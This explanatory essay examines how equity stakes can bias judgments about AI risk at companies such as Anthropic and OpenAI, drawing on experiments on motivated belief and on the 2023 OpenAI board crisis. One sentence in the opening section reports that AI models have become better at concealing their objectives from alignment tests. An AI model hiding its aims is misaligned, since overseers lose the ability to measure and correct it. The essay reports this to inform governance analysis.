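# Structural remedies for financial conflicts in judgments about AI risk

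## What a financial conflict does to a judgment about AI risk

People who judge how dangerous an AI system is often own part of the company that sells it. At AI companies such as Anthropic, researchers, managers and executives hold company stock, and a decision to hold back a model can lower its value. Judges, medical experts and financial auditors face similar conflicts, and their professions have written rules for them. Similar measures exist or are under discussion for AI: directors and safety staff who hold no stock, founders' pledges to give shares away, the sale of holdings, withdrawal from particular decisions, independent panels, and outside auditors.

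### The judgments at issue

The most visible judgment is whether to release a model, delay it or stop training it. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to tighten security and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior fits human intentions and values. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei also said the company would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

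Such a decision depends on an estimate of how likely serious harm is. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Staff must also judge whether safeguards are sufficient, for example whether their tests would reveal a model that hides its aims. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result.

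People who judge AI risk have wide discretion. In medicine, according to the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, wide discretion makes improper influence more likely, while standard methods of analysis leave less room for it. AI risk has few standard methods, and nobody can count past catastrophes to settle whether 10 percent or 25 percent is the better estimate of the risk.

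### Stakes, conflicts and structural remedies

A stake is any holding whose value to a person rises or falls with an AI company's fortunes. The usual form is a share, a unit of ownership in the company. An option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed in advance, so it gains value as the market price rises above that price. Vesting is the schedule on which employees earn shares or options by staying in the job, and those who leave early usually forfeit whatever they have not yet earned. A lock-up is an agreement that bars insiders from selling for a set time after a company first lists its shares.

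The amounts can be very large. Fore reported in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (2026) that when Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share, its 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. At least 400 early hires with $100 million or more pull up that average. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first trading day and a further 35 percent after the company's 2026 results. More shares are released from lock-up on January 5 and January 19, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Anthropic also expects to know in January whether it must extend its training delay, so some holders will first be able to sell in the same weeks that the company makes that decision.

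A person has a financial conflict when their stake could bias the judgment their role requires, whether or not it does. The National Academies likewise treat a conflict of interest in medicine as a risk arising from someone's circumstances, not as a judgment about their honesty. Status, friendship and ideology can also sway judgment, but rules focus on money because institutions can measure and regulate it more easily.

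Outsiders can rarely establish a researcher's motive, and those competent to assess a decision may be able to do so only after the damage has occurred. These limits weaken the argument, which a researcher with stock might make, that outsiders should assess the decision and ignore the stock.

A structural remedy is a rule that changes who judges, what they own or who pays them. One example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that companies file before selling stock to the public, describes a body of "financially disinterested trustees" with the power to elect a majority of the company's board. Disclosure and appeals to integrity are not structural remedies, because they let a person keep the stake and still make the judgment.

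Auditing shows how disclosure can replace a structural remedy. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) drafted strict limits on the consulting work that auditors could sell to companies they audited. The large accounting firms lobbied against the draft, and the SEC settled for a rule that let the consulting continue if companies disclosed the fees. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, point out that this rule did not prevent the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. No one can know whether the stricter draft would have prevented them.

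### Three routes from a stake to an outcome

A shaded report is one in which a financial stake leads someone to state a judgment that differs from what they believe. For example, a researcher with such a stake might believe the chance of a serious failure is 20 percent but write 5 percent in the memo.

A motivated belief is a sincere belief influenced by what the believer stands to gain. Here the researcher asks for another test whenever a result is bad, stops testing when a result is good, and arrives at 5 percent honestly. Moore and colleagues argue that most professionals with a conflict of interest form motivated beliefs, because pressure builds gradually and they do not notice their conclusions becoming biased. Their argument is based on auditors, but experiments also support it. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports that private judgments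 shifted along with public statements.

Penalties for lying, or legal protection for whistleblowers, might lead a researcher who is hiding a 20 percent estimate to disclose it, but they do not change the judgment of a researcher who sincerely believes the figure is 5 percent.

Money can also affect who makes the judgment, even if no one is biased. Suppose that five members of a safety team put the chance of serious harm at 5 percent and five put it at 25 percent, for an average of 15 percent. If three of the more worried members resign because they refuse to profit from something they think is dangerous, the average falls to about 11 percent, although nobody has changed their mind.

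Something like this may be happening at Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that drew most of its early employees from the AI safety community and has since grown to more than 5,000 people. One of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns. The company has reportedly also tried to select in the other direction, by asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. It is hard to know how much the answers reveal, because some candidates reportedly spend more than $4,000 on coaching to get through the hiring process (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*).

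A remedy that cuts one of these routes can leave another open:

| Remedy | Shaded report | Motivated belief | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No equity | Yes | Yes, for beliefs formed in the role | Changes who applies |
| Pledge | In part | In part | No |
| Divestment (selling or irrevocably giving up a stake) | Yes | In part; older beliefs may persist | May deter some candidates |
| Recusal (taking no part in a decision) | Yes, for that person | Yes, for that person | Depends on who steps in |
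| Independent panel | Yes, for its members | Yes, for its members | Depends on who picks them |
| Outside auditor | For shares, not fees | For shares, not fees | Not if the company picks the auditor |

### A worked example: the safety officer

A safety officer holds $6 million of her company's stock. She thinks a new model needs three more months of testing, and she expects the delay to cut the share price by 4 percent. If the company follows her advice, she expects to lose 0.04 × $6,000,000 = $240,000. If she thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that it will, her expected loss from recommending the delay is $120,000.

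The National Academies suggest measuring a financial interest against the typical income of the profession. Anthropic has advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers, so a $240,000 interest is 59% to 75% of a year's base pay for them.

The 4 percent is an assumption, and a delay does not always lower the share price. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent at the opening after Amodei announced the six-week postponement. A holder of $6 million would have gained about $420,000. Amodei announced other things that day, and one morning's trading is weak evidence either way. Whatever the price later does, the change the officer expects when she writes her recommendation could sway her. She could reasonably expect a fall. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit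 company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected, and *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) raised the possibility that some investors would discount the stock for that reason.

What does each remedy do to the $240,000?

If the company had paid her in cash from the start, the figure would be zero, but the company would still pay her salary and her managers would still decide on her promotion. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which sets standards for government audits, counts outside interference over an auditor's pay and promotion as a threat to independence by itself.

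A pledge to donate equity reduces the officer's personal loss from a delay but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80 percent of their equity. If the officer did the same, she would keep $1.2 million of stock, and the delay would cost her $48,000. The other $192,000 would come out of donations to causes she has chosen and may care about a great deal. She would also still own the pledged shares until she handed them over.

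Divestment would reduce the delay's cost to her to zero if she could sell everything, but a lock-up may prevent that. Under the terms that applied to Anthropic's staff, she could sell 10 percent of her stake on the first day. She would then hold $5.4 million, and the delay would cost her $216,000. After selling a further 35 percent of the original stake, she would hold $3.3 million, and the delay would still cost her $132,000. Each new grant of stock would increase her stake again.

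If she recuses herself, she keeps her whole $6 million holding and still loses the $240,000 if the delay goes ahead, but she has no say in whether it does. Whether recusal reduces the conflict depends on what her replacement owns. A colleague with the average Anthropic holding of $44 million would lose $1.76 million from the same fall in price, more than seven times as much. The company would then have a decision-maker with a larger conflict, and would lose the officer's knowledge of the model.

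Members of an independent panel who own no stock lose no money from a delay. But they would probably learn most of what they know about the model from the officer and her colleagues, and the officer still has $240,000 at stake when she decides what to show them. If the panel can only advise, executives with stock still make the decision.

An outside auditor can own no shares in a company and still have a financial conflict. Under the SEC's (2021) rules for financial audits, an accountant with any direct investment in a client, including options, is not independent. An AI auditor under the same rule would lose nothing when the share price fell. But financial auditors are paid by the organizations they audit and can be dismissed by them, which is the central problem in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*. If the AI auditor's contract is worth $300,000 a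 year and the company is likely to end it after an unwelcome finding, the auditor has more to lose than the officer.

One argument for letting the officer keep her stock is that taking it away would also remove a financial reason for caution. Suppose that releasing the model now carries a 10 percent chance of an accident that would cut the share price by 40 percent, and that three months of testing would remove this risk. Her expected loss from an early release is 0.10 × 0.40 = 4 percent of her stake, or $240,000, which exactly offsets the cost of the delay.

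The argument is reasonable for accidents that the company would pay for while she still holds the shares. It is much weaker for a catastrophe, because her loss cannot exceed $6 million however many people are hurt, and Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors distinguish two things a remedy might achieve, independence in fact and independence in appearance. Independence in fact, which the GAO calls independence of mind, means that a stake does not influence the judgment. Independence in appearance means having no ties that would lead an informed outsider to doubt the judgment. The SEC requires both, so it will not accept an accountant who is incapable of impartial judgment, or one whom a reasonable investor with all the relevant facts would consider incapable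 of it.

An officer who keeps her $6 million in stock and recommends the delay anyway may be independent in fact, meaning that she would make the same recommendation with $240,000 at risk as with nothing at risk. But outsiders have no good reason to assume so, because nobody can observe her in both positions. If she sells everything, though, anyone with the sale records can confirm that the stock is gone.

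The appearance of independence matters in its own right, because people may reject a correct judgment about whether a model is safe if the person who made it stood to profit. The danger is that a remedy can create this appearance more easily than it can create independence. After the Enron scandal, Congress required auditors to rotate every five years, but Moore and colleagues note that the requirement covers only the lead partner on an audit. The accounting firm can keep the client and the fees. They argue that such changes widen the gap between what investors expect of a clean audit and the information it provides.

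Anyone who designs or assesses a structural remedy for judgments about AI risk needs to ask whether it makes those judgments independent in fact or only in appearance. A company that mistakes apparent independence for actual independence may drop other checks it still needs.

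## What experiments show about removing a stake

Sale records can prove only that a person no longer owns a stock. Experiments can test more directly whether the person's judgment has recovered. Researchers give some people a reason to favor one answer, give others no such reason or tell them about it later, and compare what the groups conclude from the same evidence.

Most payments in these experiments are a few cents or a few dollars. The results are still useful for deciding when to remove a stake, and whether someone who has already acted on it should judge the same question again.

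### Learning the evidence before the stake

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) describes an early experiment on timing, in which pairs of people were asked to settle a motorcyclist's $100,000 lawsuit against a car driver. Both members of a pair read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and knew that they had the same information. Before negotiating, each wrote down what they considered a fair settlement.

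Some participants learned their side before reading the testimony, and others learned it afterwards. Pairs who knew their sides first reached agreement less often. The proposed explanation is that people who know their side interpret the facts in its favor as they read, so the two begin negotiating with different ideas of what is fair.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Settlements were again less frequent when participants knew their side first, but the effect was substantially smaller than in the original, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

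A safety officer is closer to an adviser than to a litigant, because someone else relies on what she recommends. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, studied 9,323 people in the role of adviser. Each recommended product A or product B to a client who knew nothing about either. Product A had a 60 percent chance of paying the client $2. Product B was equally likely to be good, with an 80 percent chance of paying $2, or bad, with a 40 percent chance. Before any evidence came in, both were worth $1.20 on average.

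The adviser then saw one randomly drawn ball from product B, worth either $2 or $0. A $0 ball raised the probability that B was the bad version from 50 to 75 percent and lowered B's expected value to $1.00. An adviser with a 15-cent commission for recommending B then had a conflict, because recommending B would cost the client 20 cents on average. An adviser with a commission for A had a conflict after a $2 ball, because recommending A would cost the client about 13 cents on average.

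In the first experiment, 299 advisers were randomly assigned to learn about their commission either before or after they saw the draw. All of them knew both facts before making a recommendation. When the commission and the evidence favored different products, 79 percent of advisers who saw the commission first recommended the product that earned them the commission, compared with 62 percent of those who saw the evidence first. When both favored the same product, the order made almost no difference (89 and 86 percent).

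Showing advisers the commission and the evidence on the same screen did not help. They behaved like advisers who had seen the commission first, so the protection came from taking in the evidence before learning about the commission.

Showing advisers the evidence before telling them about their commission reduced self-serving advice, but 62 percent still gave the advice that earned them 15 cents. Postponing knowledge of a stake is a weaker measure than removing the stake, and this experiment did not include advisers whose commission was removed before they saw the draw.

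An AI company can't make its researchers forget that they own stock. The closest it can come is to remove the stake before the test results arrive. If an officer is going to divest, she should do it before the evaluation of a new model begins, not between the evaluation and the release decision. If the company can't arrange this in time, it could ask someone without stock to read the results first and record an assessment.

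### Leaving the choice to the adviser

Some people might protect their judgment from a financial stake if their company let them. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia tested this by letting advisers choose whether to see the evidence or their own incentive first. Among 712 people who said they worked in finance, insurance or legal services, 55 percent chose to see the evidence first, compared with 45 percent in a general online sample.

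The advisers might not have cared which they saw first, so the researchers charged for the choice. When seeing the commission first cost 5 cents, a third of the commission, 41 percent of advisers still paid. When seeing the evidence first cost the same amount, 30 percent paid. Among those who preferred to see the evidence first, 41 percent of the online sample and 53 percent of the professionals said they wanted to limit bias in their own evaluation.

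Advisers did not always get the order they asked for. They received it with a probability of 75 percent, which allowed the researchers to separate the effect of the order from the character of the people who chose it:

- Advisers who wanted to see the commission first, but had to look at the evidence first, were about 10 percentage points less likely to follow a conflicting commission than those who got their wish.
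- Advisers who wanted to see the evidence first and got it were 9 points less likely to follow the commission than those who wanted the same thing but saw the commission first.

These results support making a remedy compulsory. The rule changed the advice of people who would have declined it, and those who asked for protection did worse when they didn't get it. A voluntary scheme would also tend to miss some of the people it is meant for, because advisers who scored as more selfish on a separate task were more likely to want to see the commission first. That link was weak, though. Advisers who scored one standard deviation higher on selfishness were only about 3 percentage points more likely to want this.

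The person who designs the procedure may also have a stake. In a further experiment, 498 third parties chose the order in which an adviser would see information. Some earned 15 cents if the adviser recommended the commissioned product, and others earned it if the adviser recommended the better product for the client. Those paid for the better recommendation were more likely to put the evidence first. Evidently some people understand how the order affects the advice and will use it in their own favor. A company's executives might do the same if they decide who sees a model's test results and when.

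### How a payment can suppress a warning

To test whether the commission changed what advisers believed or only what they recommended, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia asked them afterwards how likely product B was to be the bad version, and compared the answers with the correct calculation. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the evidence) to 1 (responding fully to it), advisers who chose to see the commission first and got their choice scored 0.27 for unwelcome evidence. Those who chose to see the evidence first and got their choice scored 0.35.

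Beliefs therefore moved, but advisers who saw the commission first also responded less to *welcome* evidence, with a score of 0.32 compared with 0.44 for the others. Much of the effect may be inattention to whatever comes second. The researchers found only weak evidence that these advisers also suppressed bad news more.

They explain the results with a model adapted from the economists Bénabou and Tirole. It divides the adviser into an earlier self, who decides what to do with the evidence, and a later self, who makes the recommendation using whatever the earlier self passed on. In simplified notation:

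- *b* is the payment for recommending the product.
- *m* is the moral cost, in the same units, of recommending it when it is the worse choice.
- *r* is the later self's estimate of the probability that it is the worse choice.

The later self recommends the product if *m* × *r* is no greater than *b*. If she has received the warning, *r* is 1. If she has received nothing, she has to consider why. Perhaps the earlier self never took in the evidence, or perhaps she took it in and suppressed it. Let *φ* be the probability, before any evidence, that the product is the worse choice. Let *λ* be the probability that the earlier self takes in the evidence, and *p* the probability that she suppresses a warning she has taken in. Then after silence:

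*r* = [*λpφ* + (1 − *λ*)*φ*] / [*λpφ* + (1 − *λ*)]

As the earlier self suppresses warnings more often, *r* rises, because silence becomes more suspicious. This limits how much she can suppress before the later self starts to refuse.

An invented example shows why it matters whether an adviser sees the payment or the evidence first. Let *b* be 1, let *φ* be 0.5, and let the later self's moral cost be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.5. Even the most scrupulous later self will then recommend the product after silence, as long as *r* is no higher than two thirds. Suppose that an adviser who sees the payment first takes in the evidence half the time (*λ* = 0.5). A selfish earlier self can then suppress every warning she notices, because *r* is exactly two thirds. If seeing the evidence first raises *λ* to 0.8, she can suppress only a quarter of them before *r* reaches two thirds.

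In the first case, no warning reaches the later self, and she always recommends the worse product. In the second, a warning gets through 60 percent of the time, and a third of the later selves who receive one refuse to recommend that product, so the rate of bad recommendations falls to 80 percent. As in the experiment, changing the order helps, but the payment and most of the bad advice remain.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia wrote the model for one person, but the arithmetic also fits two people in a company. Suppose the earlier self is a tester and the later self is an executive, and both own stock. The executive gains 1 from a release and has a moral cost of 1.2. If the tester reports that the model is dangerous, the executive refuses, because 1.2 is more than 1. If the tester is in denial and says nothing, the executive's expected moral cost is 1.2 × 2/3 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so he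 approves. Bénabou has also studied how distorted beliefs can lead a whole organization to deny wrongdoing.

If a panel member with no stake replaces the executive, *b* is zero, and she gains nothing by ignoring or suppressing a warning. But she can still misread the tester's silence. If she assumes that he reports every problem he notices, her estimate of the danger stays at 50 percent when he reports nothing, although the correct figure is 67 percent. Taking away her stock can't correct that error. She needs direct access to the test results, or a tester who has no stock either.

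### What remains after the payment ends

Many people who judge AI risk have owned stock for years, so a company can't always remove the stake before they see the evidence. *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice* (Chen and Gesche, 2016) describes an experiment on what happens when a payment stops.

Advisers recommended one of three risky investments to a client who lacked the information to judge them. Only people who enjoy risk for its own sake should prefer the riskiest one. One group of advisers could earn a small bonus by recommending it, and a control group could not. More than half of the advisers who could earn the bonus recommended the riskiest investment, compared with almost nobody in the control group.

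The bonus then ended, and each adviser chose one of the same investments for themselves. Slightly under 10 percent of the control group picked the riskiest option, and the advisers who had been offered the bonus were almost three times as likely to pick it. When these advisers advised a second client, still without a bonus, they recommended it in 30 percent of cases, while the control group again almost never did. *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, the underlying paper by Chen and Gesche, reports in its abstract that advisers with a past bonus chose or recommended the risky option up to six times as often as the control group.

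The advisers' choices for themselves suggest that they had come to believe their own advice. An adviser who had merely shaded her first recommendation to earn the bonus would have had no reason to take the bad investment herself. Chen and Gesche's explanation is that switching to a safer option would have meant admitting that they had given the earlier advice for the bonus. People who dislike seeing themselves as corruptible avoid that admission by coming to think that the risky option is good, and they then mislead the second client without feeling guilty.

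Ending the bonus reduced the share of advisers recommending the riskiest investment from more than half to 30 percent. Removing a payment late is better than leaving it in place, but it doesn't return people to where they would have been without the payment.

The experiment also leaves a gap that matters for AI companies, because all the advisers had made a recommendation while the bonus was on offer. On Chen and Gesche's account, people go on defending that earlier recommendation, so someone who has held stock but never assessed a model would have less to defend. People may also recover from the bias more easily when new evidence gives them a respectable reason to change their minds, which the advisers did not have.

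Chen and Gesche expect the problem to be worse outside the laboratory. Britain's Retail Distribution Review banned commission-based financial advice, and they argue that such bans may take considerable time to work because advisers who earned commissions for years will keep defending what they used to recommend. AI researchers who have held stock through several releases, and argued for each release, are in a similar position.

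The order of events therefore matters for the safety officer with $6 million in stock. Suppose she writes a memo in March that puts the risk of serious harm at 5 percent, sells all her stock in April, and reviews the memo in May. By then she has no stake, and an outsider who checks her holdings will find no conflict. But she may still defend the 5 percent estimate because she made it. It would be better for the memo to be reviewed by someone who held no stock in March and had no part in writing it.

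### Bias without a financial stake

If money distorts judgment, a company might pay its evaluators a fixed fee and add a reward for accuracy. Moore and colleagues tested both ideas in the experiments where they found that private judgments move with public ones.

In the first of two role-plays, 112 people worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. They all read the same information about a company called E-Settle. The agents first advised their own side on the company's value, then gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. The experimenter asked for an impartial figure and paid agents an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

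Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million. Deliberate shading probably does not explain the gap, because neither the buyer nor the seller would see an agent's private figure, and the agent could only lose money by distorting it. The midpoint of the two averages, $13.7 million, is very close to the professors' valuation, so the two groups missed that valuation by similar amounts in opposite directions.

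The agents worked under three pay schemes. Some received a fixed $9, some shared in their client's gains, and some could hope for up to $10 of future business from the client. The scheme did not significantly affect the private valuations, and agents on the fixed fee were biased too. But it did affect what agents told their clients. About half of the agents on the first two schemes endorsed the client's valuation unchanged, compared with only 17 percent of those hoping for future business. When agents in this last group suggested a revision, they usually proposed a more extreme figure in the client's favor.

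The experiment had only 56 agents, spread over two sides and three pay schemes, or about nine in each combination, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of money on belief. It does establish that bias can occur when the judge has no financial reason for it.

In a second role-play, again with 112 people, every agent received the fixed $9 and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. Sellers' agents valued the company at $16.5 million and buyers' agents at $11.3 million. Agents who never met their clients favored them by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the others. That difference is suggestive but could be due to chance.

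Professional experience did not prevent the effect either. Moore and colleagues gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors at a Big Four accounting firm. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29 percent of the time and the second group 21 percent. These auditors had reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction, and the study's consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

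The researchers also asked some of the auditors to work out the right accounting themselves before judging the company's version, but this made no significant difference. These auditors already knew who had hired them when they began, so the finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the results on timing. Forming an independent view first seems to help only if the person doesn't yet know which answer would be convenient.

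These results imply that AI companies can achieve only so much by paying evaluators a salary without stock, because the evaluators still report to managers who want to release the model. To remove the influence of working for one side, a company would have to change whom evaluators report to, for example by having them report to a body outside that management.

### Why knowing about a bias is not enough

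Disclosure relies on someone to correct for the stake, and the person with the conflict is unlikely to do it well. Buyers' agents in the first role-play thought their role had lowered their private valuations by $130,000 on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. Sellers' agents also underestimated their bias.

The agents were also overconfident. In the second role-play, 57 percent of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25 percent of all the agents' valuations were that close. So a safety officer who says she has allowed for the influence of her stock may be sincere and still have allowed for far too little.

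Disclosure also leaves readers unable to tell whether a conflict has affected a judgment. In the advice game, 84 percent of clients followed the recommendation they received. Knowing that an adviser had a commission might have made them more cautious, but it would not have told them whether that adviser's recommendation reflected the evidence or the commission. Similarly, if an officer who holds $6 million in stock puts the risk at 5 percent, the true figure might be 5 percent or 20 percent, and a reader cannot tell which from the size of the holding. Cain, whose dissertation describes many such shortcomings of disclosure, suggests that they depend partly on the organization in which the disclosure takes place.

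### From 15 cents to $240,000

The safety officer stands to lose $240,000 if the company delays its model. That is 1.6 million times the usual commission in the advice game, and no laboratory has the budget to run an experiment with a stake that large.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia raised the stakes tenfold for 275 advisers and a hundredfold, to a commission of $15, for 110 others. The effect of information order did not change significantly. These groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest change in the effect, but there is no sign that it disappears when commissions are larger. The finance and legal professionals also followed their commissions about as often as the other participants.

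Another test measured how the size of the commission affects people's willingness to pay 5 cents to see it first. With a commission of 1 cent, 13 percent paid, compared with 41 percent at 15 cents and 44 percent at 30 cents. The low figure at 1 cent is unsurprising, since the price was higher than the commission. The small rise from 15 to 30 cents suggests that the demand for self-deception levels off.

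In the model, once the payment exceeds a person's highest possible moral cost, she will recommend the product with the warning in full view and has no need to deceive herself. Very large holdings might therefore produce more knowingly slanted reports and fewer motivated beliefs. If so, penalties for lying and protection for whistleblowers would help more in AI companies than one would expect from the small-stakes experiments. But the moral cost rises too, because bad advice in the experiment cost a client at most 20 cents on average, and bad advice about a dangerous AI model could kill people. Nobody knows whether the payment or the moral cost grows faster as the holdings get larger.

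Stock is also a less direct incentive than a commission. The adviser's 15 cents follow directly from her recommendation, while the officer's loss depends on whether executives listen to her and how investors react. Moore and colleagues argue that immediate and clear incentives influence judgment more than distant and uncertain ones, which would make a dollar of stock less corrupting than a dollar of commission. But advisers in the game knew the exact odds of every draw, while evidence about AI risk is far more open to interpretation, so an officer who wants a reassuring reading of it will have many more to choose from.

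Because of these differences, the laboratory percentages are a poor guide to how much a remedy would change judgments at an AI company. The results on timing are easier to apply there because they concern the order in which a person encounters the stake and the evidence. A company can control that order whatever the holding is worth, and can easily schedule the sale before the evaluation.

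## Reserving board votes for directors without a stake: OpenAI

A company can decide who votes on a question even when it can't control what everyone who works there owns. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took this approach in 2019. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI more capable than people, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it created a for-profit company in which investors and employees could earn a return. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company.

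### The 2019 rule

When OpenAI (2019) announced the for-profit company, it allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake in the company at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and staff might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay money out to them.

The second limit depends on the first, because if seven of eight directors held stock, one person would decide every conflicted question. The board had eight members in March 2019, so no more than three could hold a stake, and at least five would be free to vote. The rule may have become stricter later, since *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired* (Mathews, 2023) reported that no director could hold a financial interest in OpenAI.

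OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a conflict existed. If the whole board decided, directors with a stake could help determine whether they could vote. Suppose three of the eight directors own stock and want to release a model early. If the board treats the release as a conflict, only the other five vote, and the release needs three of them. If the board treats it as a technical matter, all eight vote, and the three with stock need only two of the others. A payout to investors is an obvious conflict, but a release is easy to describe as a technical matter. OpenAI could have prevented this by letting only directors without a stake classify decisions, or by treating every release as a conflict.

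### Outside the rule: Altman's other investments

The rule covered only stakes in OpenAI's for-profit company. A director could own part of a supplier, run a business that bought from OpenAI, or be a close friend of someone who did either, and still vote as a director without a stake.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a director, owns no OpenAI stock directly. But a document from a 2026 trial listed his stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The largest, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), were $1.7 billion in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant; $633 million in the payments company Stripe; and $258 million in Retro Biosciences. Altman was also friends with Helion's founders.

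Helion agreed in 2024 to secure future energy for OpenAI. GeekWire reported that Altman testified he had recused himself from the deal, which he said covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". But he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and had vouched for the deal. He also acknowledged spending a large part of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power while he chaired Helion's board. Someone who is recused only from the final vote can still influence which deals reach that vote.

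Altman helped negotiate a $200 million data deal with Reddit while he held a large stake in the company, which he had sold by the end of 2025. He said that the board would approve the final terms, that other people were in the room, and that the board had asked him to join because he had the most context. Recusal is difficult when the person with the conflict also has the most context. The trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether these arrangements were proper. The court rejected the claims of Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, because he had filed them too late, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*.

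The sums are large enough to matter for judgments about AI risk. If OpenAI slowed down and investors expected AI companies to need less power, Helion's value might fall. A 4 percent fall would cost Altman about $68 million, more than 280 times the safety officer's $240,000. The link between a delay and a loss is much weaker than in her case, because a three-month delay to one model might not affect Helion at all, though a long pause across the industry could.

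In an interview published by Vanity Fair in October 2026, Altman called his lack of equity a mistake. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he wishes he had taken the stock, and that he has a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, a startup investor. He described going without equity as "this big trust-destroying thing" because, he said, most people don't think about the world that way.

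Altman's experience suggests that giving up shares does not guarantee even the appearance of independence. People who expect an executive to want money may look for a hidden motive, and in his case they found his $2 billion in holdings in companies that deal with OpenAI. Taking OpenAI stock would have made his motives easier to understand, but it would have given him a larger and more direct conflict. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, revealed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion, so a 4 percent fall in its value would cost him $1.2 billion.

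### November 2023 as a test

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as a director. It announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" and gave no further explanation (Fortune, 2023). The four remaining directors were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

Investors had little formal power to contest the decision, as OpenAI had intended when it designed the arrangement. Mathews points out that the venture capital firms had no board seats and no control over the company, and that the decision surprised them.

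Employees had a more immediate interest. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy up to $1 billion of shares from staff and other holders, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price. If OpenAI's 700 or so employees had sold all $1 billion of shares, they would have received about $1.4 million each on average. The true average would probably have been lower, because former staff and investors could sell too.

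By Monday more than 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned, and soon nearly all of the company's employees had signed. According to *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023), one of the venture capital firms had apparently helped draft the letter. Sutskever also signed, although he had been instrumental in the dismissal.

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, meanwhile announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group. Microsoft also owned the data centers on which OpenAI trained and ran all its models. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn, whom Mathews quotes, argued that OpenAI had in effect handed control to Microsoft by relying on one company for most of its cash and computing power.

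Altman was chief executive again by late Tuesday night, and the share sale was back on track, The Information reported. Sutskever later testified that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

A board can judge independently and still lack the power to make its decision hold. Even if no stake influenced the four directors, their decision could last only if other people kept working at OpenAI, supplying it and funding it, and many of those people did have stakes. OpenAI had tried to prepare for this. According to its 2019 announcement, every employee and investor signed an agreement that the company's duty to its mission came first, even if they lost their entire financial stake. Employees who signed could still resign.

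Nobody can tell how much the money influenced the staff, since someone with no shares might also have signed the letter. Many of the staff supported the leader they were losing, the board had not explained his removal, and they may have feared for the company itself.

### Process and candor

According to a competing account, the board failed because it handled the dismissal badly. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The board had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and, in OpenAI's words, "did not anticipate that its actions would destabilize the Company".

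The Letter Two's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Resumes Board Role Amid New Appointments, Probe Conclusion* (2024) reports that the review also found the board had acted quickly, without warning the people affected or giving Altman a chance to respond. O'Brien and Hadero reported that the review concluded the board had acted in good faith and within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

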